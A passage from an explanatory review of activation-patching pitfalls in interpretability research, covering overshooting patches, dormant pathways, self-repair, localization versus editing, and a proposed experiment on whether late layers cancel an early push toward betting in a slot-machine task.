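Even a value from a real prompt can create an unnatural state, because the rest of the run comes from a different prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give an example from Pythia-410m in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They copied the states at the adjective and the verb from one film review into a review with the opposite sentiment. At layers 14 and 15, this moved the answer about 20 per cent further than replacing the whole review did. The other six models in that comparison did not show this overshoot.

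Patches along a learned direction can overshoot much further. One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. In a small Qwen model, patching the final state along such a direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, from making the desired answer as likely as possible to matching the effect of the whole prompt. Most of the excess disappeared, so the method was largely responsible for it.

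Patching is still useful, but these results favour small changes within the range that real prompts produce. Researchers can also check whether patching one direction has a bigger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. If it does, the rest of the state must have the opposite effect, at least approximately, and the bigger effect isn't stronger evidence.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can also open a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input, x:

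hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero in ordinary runs. Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears completely successful even though unit 3, which it left unchanged, carried the signal in both ordinary runs.

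Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". To try to change the answer to "John", the researchers replaced the whole activity of one feedforward layer with its activity from a sentence with the names in the other order. This widened the gap between the two names by 8 per cent. Patching a single learned direction in the same layer reduced the gap by 46.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of that direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent.

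Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this last test also rejects good explanations. They applied it to unit 3 of the small network, which does carry the signal. In the example above, patching what remains of unit 3's direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts often contribute to such a prediction, so a part that closes half the gap matters even if it seldom changes the prediction by itself.

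The objection to the test is good, but it doesn't explain why the whole layer had so little effect. Either two parts of the layer normally cancel each other out, or the patch created an influence that the layer doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues think the first is unlikely because they expect to find such directions in many layers. Both possibilities are a problem for a claim about a veto, because a late "safe" direction that makes the model quit when patched might do nothing in an ordinary game.

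### Later layers that make up for damage

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late feedforward layers, which normally lowered the score of the leading word, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A layer that normally adds 10 points could therefore seem to add only 3.

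Self-repair is common but irregular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families, and it sometimes overshot the original effect. They traced some of the self-repair to the rescaling step before the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the main heads for a task revealed their backups, but removing random sets of heads did not, even when it did similar damage, so self-repair isn't a general reaction to damage.

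The effects of removing several components don't simply add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads that make up a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which lowered the right answer's lead by about 4.7 points. Removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.7.

Self-repair makes causation harder to measure, but it is useful evidence about cancellation. The late feedforward layers suppress the leading word less when support for it is removed, as a cancelling layer should. However, they do this when the model recalls ordinary facts, where there is no impulse to restrain.

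### Locating a fact and editing it

Changing a model's behaviour by intervening at a particular place may not confirm that the decision happens there, as work on facts shows. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the original activity a few layers at a time, and noted which layers brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights of single layers to replace each fact with a false one.

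The patching results barely predicted where the edits would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. This may be partly because average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for patching to predict. But facts that seemed to be stored at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, were slightly harder to change there.

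When Hase and colleagues designed an edit to resemble the patching experiment more closely, patching results did become related to the edit's success, though the choice of layer still predicted success much better. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because an edit can work by opening a dormant pathway, even if the fact isn't stored in the edited weights. Similarly, if steering at layer 20 makes a model quit, then intervening there can change the decision, but the model may normally make it somewhere else.

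### Several explanations for the same results

Two explanations can agree on every single patch and still disagree about what the model does. Suppose that the early push towards "Bet" is normally 2 points and that a late layer gives "Quit" 1 point more than the push it receives. Compare these rules for the final lead of "Bet":

Rule 1: lead = push − late points

Rule 2: lead = push − late points + (push − 2) × (late points − push − 1)

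| Patch | Push | Late points | Lead by rule 1 | Lead by rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Raise the push | 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove the late points | 2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Do both | 4 | 0 | +4 | −6 |

The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever researchers patch only one place, so only the double patch reveals that one model would bet and the other would quit. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that such hidden terms exist for simple connections between two components, and that they make up a larger share of the possible explanations as the number of components grows.

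In real models, across 185 runs, single patches could in principle distinguish all the explanations Kadu and colleagues considered. But patching two places at once usually gave much stronger evidence about the term that single patches miss in the simple case. They also directly tested a pair of heads from the GPT-2 name task. With the later head's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6 per cent of its typical size. The single-patch result carried over well in that case, but a researcher couldn't have known this without the double patch.

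Flexible methods make it even easier for a wrong explanation to pass. Kadu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the point that mechanistic explanations are not unique. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, found that a fitted map between a network and an explanation can score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. They suggest that the map may learn the task itself, in which case a high score partly reflects what the map learned.

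### Patches close to the output

The most important confound for the claim that safe features come late is distance from the output. The last token's final state fixes the output, so copying that whole state must succeed even if the answer was already determined at layer 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for prompts of equal length, copying the states of all tokens at any one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt, so this can't show where a decision is made either.

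Patches to a single feature have no such guarantee, but distance can still distort them. Suppose that each later layer removes a tenth of whatever a patch has added. A patch that adds 2 points to "Quit" at layer 25 of a 32-layer model has six layers left to pass through, and

2 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.06

points reach the output. The same patch at layer 31 delivers all 2 points. The later feature would look almost twice as powerful, although both patches gave the same initial push. Lee and colleagues searched only layers 25 to 31 and found most of the effective safe features in the last three, where this advantage is greatest.

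Later layers can amplify a change as well as weaken it. COAI Research reported that steering gpt-oss-20b affected refusal most at about layers 12 to 17 and not at all at the final layer. Kompella and Mahajan also found Sarvam harder to steer towards refusal at later layers. So closeness to the output doesn't always inflate an effect, and researchers have to measure the effect of an unrelated feature of the same strength at each layer.

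The earliest layer where a patch works is usually more informative than the layer where it works best. If copying the last token's state at layer 18 changes the output from "Bet" to "Quit", the information that separates the two runs had reached that token by layer 18. A larger effect at layer 30 adds little. But the layer-18 state might contain only the balance and recent results, and the model might use them to choose in a later layer, so the patch doesn't show where the decision is made.

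### An experiment to separate cancellation from addition

Ahmad and colleagues have already run a test close to the one proposed earlier for cancellation, which varies the early push and measures the late layer's response. Using true and false statements, they found one or two neurons in each of four chat models that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and at each step measured how much various later units helped or hurt the right verdict.

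Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the early signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal, less strongly as it weakened, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses also predicted those at two further doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model and that removing the early signal only reduces it.

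This is good evidence that later units in chat models can respond to an earlier signal by opposing it. But it comes from a single task, and the researchers chose the units because their outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the 52 to 16 split may not hold elsewhere. The earlier signal also indicates that a statement is true, which is different from an impulse to act.

For the slot machine, researchers could choose one prompt and find an early direction that raises the score of "Bet". They could look for it by comparing prompts with the same balance and results but different instructions. They would then set that direction to several strengths within its natural range and fit

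late points for "Quit" = fixed part + k × early push towards "Bet"

The value k is the fraction of any added push that the late layers cancel, so their contribution stays the same at 0 and offsets the whole addition at 1. A veto with a threshold would show up as a bend in the line relating their contribution to the size of the push. Measuring all the late layers together would allow for a veto that several of them share.

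The early push can reach the output either directly through the running sum or by changing what the late layers compute. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to separate such routes. In this case, researchers would send the stronger push only to the late layers and leave the direct route unchanged. They would also fix the rescaling factors and hold the model's danger signal at its normal strength, because the late layers might otherwise be responding to changes in those instead of to the push.

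The interaction score described earlier can't replace this experiment, because it can be zero even when the late layer completely cancels the early push. This happens in a model whose late layer always gives "Quit" 1 point more than the early push gives "Bet", since every step is a simple sum. The double patch by Kadu and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because it holds the later head's output fixed, and cancellation requires that output to change.

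If k turned out to be 0, the late layers might be contributing independently to the decision or expressing an earlier danger signal. Researchers could tell these apart by keeping the push fixed and varying the danger signal. If k were clearly above 0, the late layers would be cancelling part of the push, but they might do the same to any leading word. To check, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with an early push towards "Quit", and with a choice between tea and coffee. A veto aimed at gambling should oppose a push towards "Bet" more strongly than an equal push towards "Quit", tea or coffee.
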